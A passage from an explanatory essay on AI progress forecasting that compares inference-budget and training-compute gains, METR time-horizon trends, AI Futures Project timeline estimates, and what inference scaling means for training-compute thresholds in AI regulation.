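The total gain is twelvefold. If the budget rises first, it adds nothing, and the newer model accounts for the whole gain. If the model changes first, it accounts for a factor of two, and the larger budget accounts for a factor of six. Ord's calculation changes the model first, while the AI Futures reply compares the two models with large budgets.

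In this example, the older model was at a ceiling and the newer one was short of tokens at the small budget. Training raised the ceiling, but the newer model needed more tokens to reach it. The percentages in Ord's table show that users had to pay for much longer answers to get the full benefit of the training. They do not show that the older Claude model could have made the same gains by writing more.

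The AI Futures Project has since forecast faster growth. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because METR's revised task suite showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

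### A higher start or a steeper return

Kokotajlo has also suggested asking whether newer models start from a higher level or get more out of each increase in budget. Either change raises the budget at which people overtake agents. Suppose the agent is ahead by d points at $100, the person gains B points per tenfold increase in spending, and the agent gains b. The curves cross at

$100 × 10^(d / (B − b))

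With d = 10, B = 20 and b = 10, that is $1,000. In the table, either the agent's lead at $100 grows by 3 points a year, or its return to spending improves by 2 points a year.

| Year | Crossing with a growing lead | Crossing with a steeper return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $4,600 |
| 3 | $7,900 | $32,000 |
| 4 | $16,000 | $10 million |
| 5 | $32,000 | None |

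If the agent's lead grows, the crossing point rises exponentially at a steady rate. If its return to spending gets steeper, the crossing point follows much the same path at first, then rises sharply and disappears once the agent gains as much from extra money as a person does. Two or three years of crossing points would hardly distinguish these cases. Budget curves could distinguish them earlier because they measure the agent's return to spending directly.

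*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applies a similar idea to how success varies with task length, and finds the length at which METR's human testers become more reliable than the model. This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date fitted the human-relative horizon better than an exponential did, while the exponential fitted the 50% horizon slightly better.

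The faster trend depends heavily on the human data. METR's testers often gave up on long tasks, and the curve fitted to their results implies that people would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks. The estimated slopes of the models' curves are also noisy, and which type of growth is favored depends on which models are included. The result also does not carry over to METR's usual measure, the 50% horizon, which becomes infinite only if success rates stop falling altogether as tasks get longer.

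There is a separate argument that growth in the usual horizons will accelerate. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* observes that people handle very long projects by planning, keeping track of their work and dividing it into stages. An agent with those skills may need few new ones to go from a year-long project to a much longer one. In its January note, METR also sees a good argument that an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite horizon. But there is little data on how quickly growth would accelerate, and METR notes that this assumption alone can move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

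### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

When a capability ceiling blocks progress, the forecast depends on how much compute it takes to train a better model. From OpenAI's charts for o1, Ord estimated that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI doubts this figure because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and training methods have probably improved since. It also notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference, so more inference cannot substitute for training on those tasks.

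The exchange rate also matters for regulation. Some proposals restrict AI models whose training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), exceeds a threshold. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that a shift toward inference could profoundly affect such governance, because developers might get dangerous capabilities from a model below the threshold by running it for longer.

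*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this against public benchmark results. It combined scores and output-token counts from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It covered four benchmarks of science, mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents. It sorted the results into eight bands by token use and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

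For every half-year of model releases, the averages showed diminishing returns and then plateaued. Later models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and the token count of the best-scoring model generally rose over time, except on the long-document benchmark. The slope of the gains showed no consistent trend.

These curves compare different models by the tokens they used rather than the tokens they were allowed, so they are not budget curves. The data also leave out repeated attempts and consist mostly of questions far shorter than an agent's tasks, so they provide little evidence about plateaus on long projects.

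To estimate the exchange rate between training and inference compute, Ruiloba Portilla compared the tokens that models with different amounts of training needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. The token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders, but they come from one score on one benchmark, and many of the training figures are estimates.

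The rate probably varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models, the larger trained with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to appear on harder benchmarks, which suggests that extra inference is a poor replacement for training on those tasks.

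The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those above 10²². At the estimated rate, a developer just below the ban could match a model with ten times the training compute by using 14 to 25 times the tokens. That is affordable for many purposes, so a regulator would have to set the threshold below the training compute normally needed for the capability it wants to prevent. Matching a model with a thousand times the training compute would take roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times the tokens, if the rate held that far. The plateaus suggest it would not, which is why Ruiloba Portilla still considers training thresholds useful.

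A developer could also use inference to get past a ceiling indirectly, by running a model at great expense and training the next model on its best answers. The new model might then do in a few tokens what the old one could do only with many, and extra inference could extend its abilities further. Falling costs make this easier. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, much faster than Epoch AI's estimate, though the figure varied enormously with the score chosen. Public data do not show whether companies have made this process work. If they have, a larger inference budget today could raise the next model's ceiling, even where it cannot raise the current model's.
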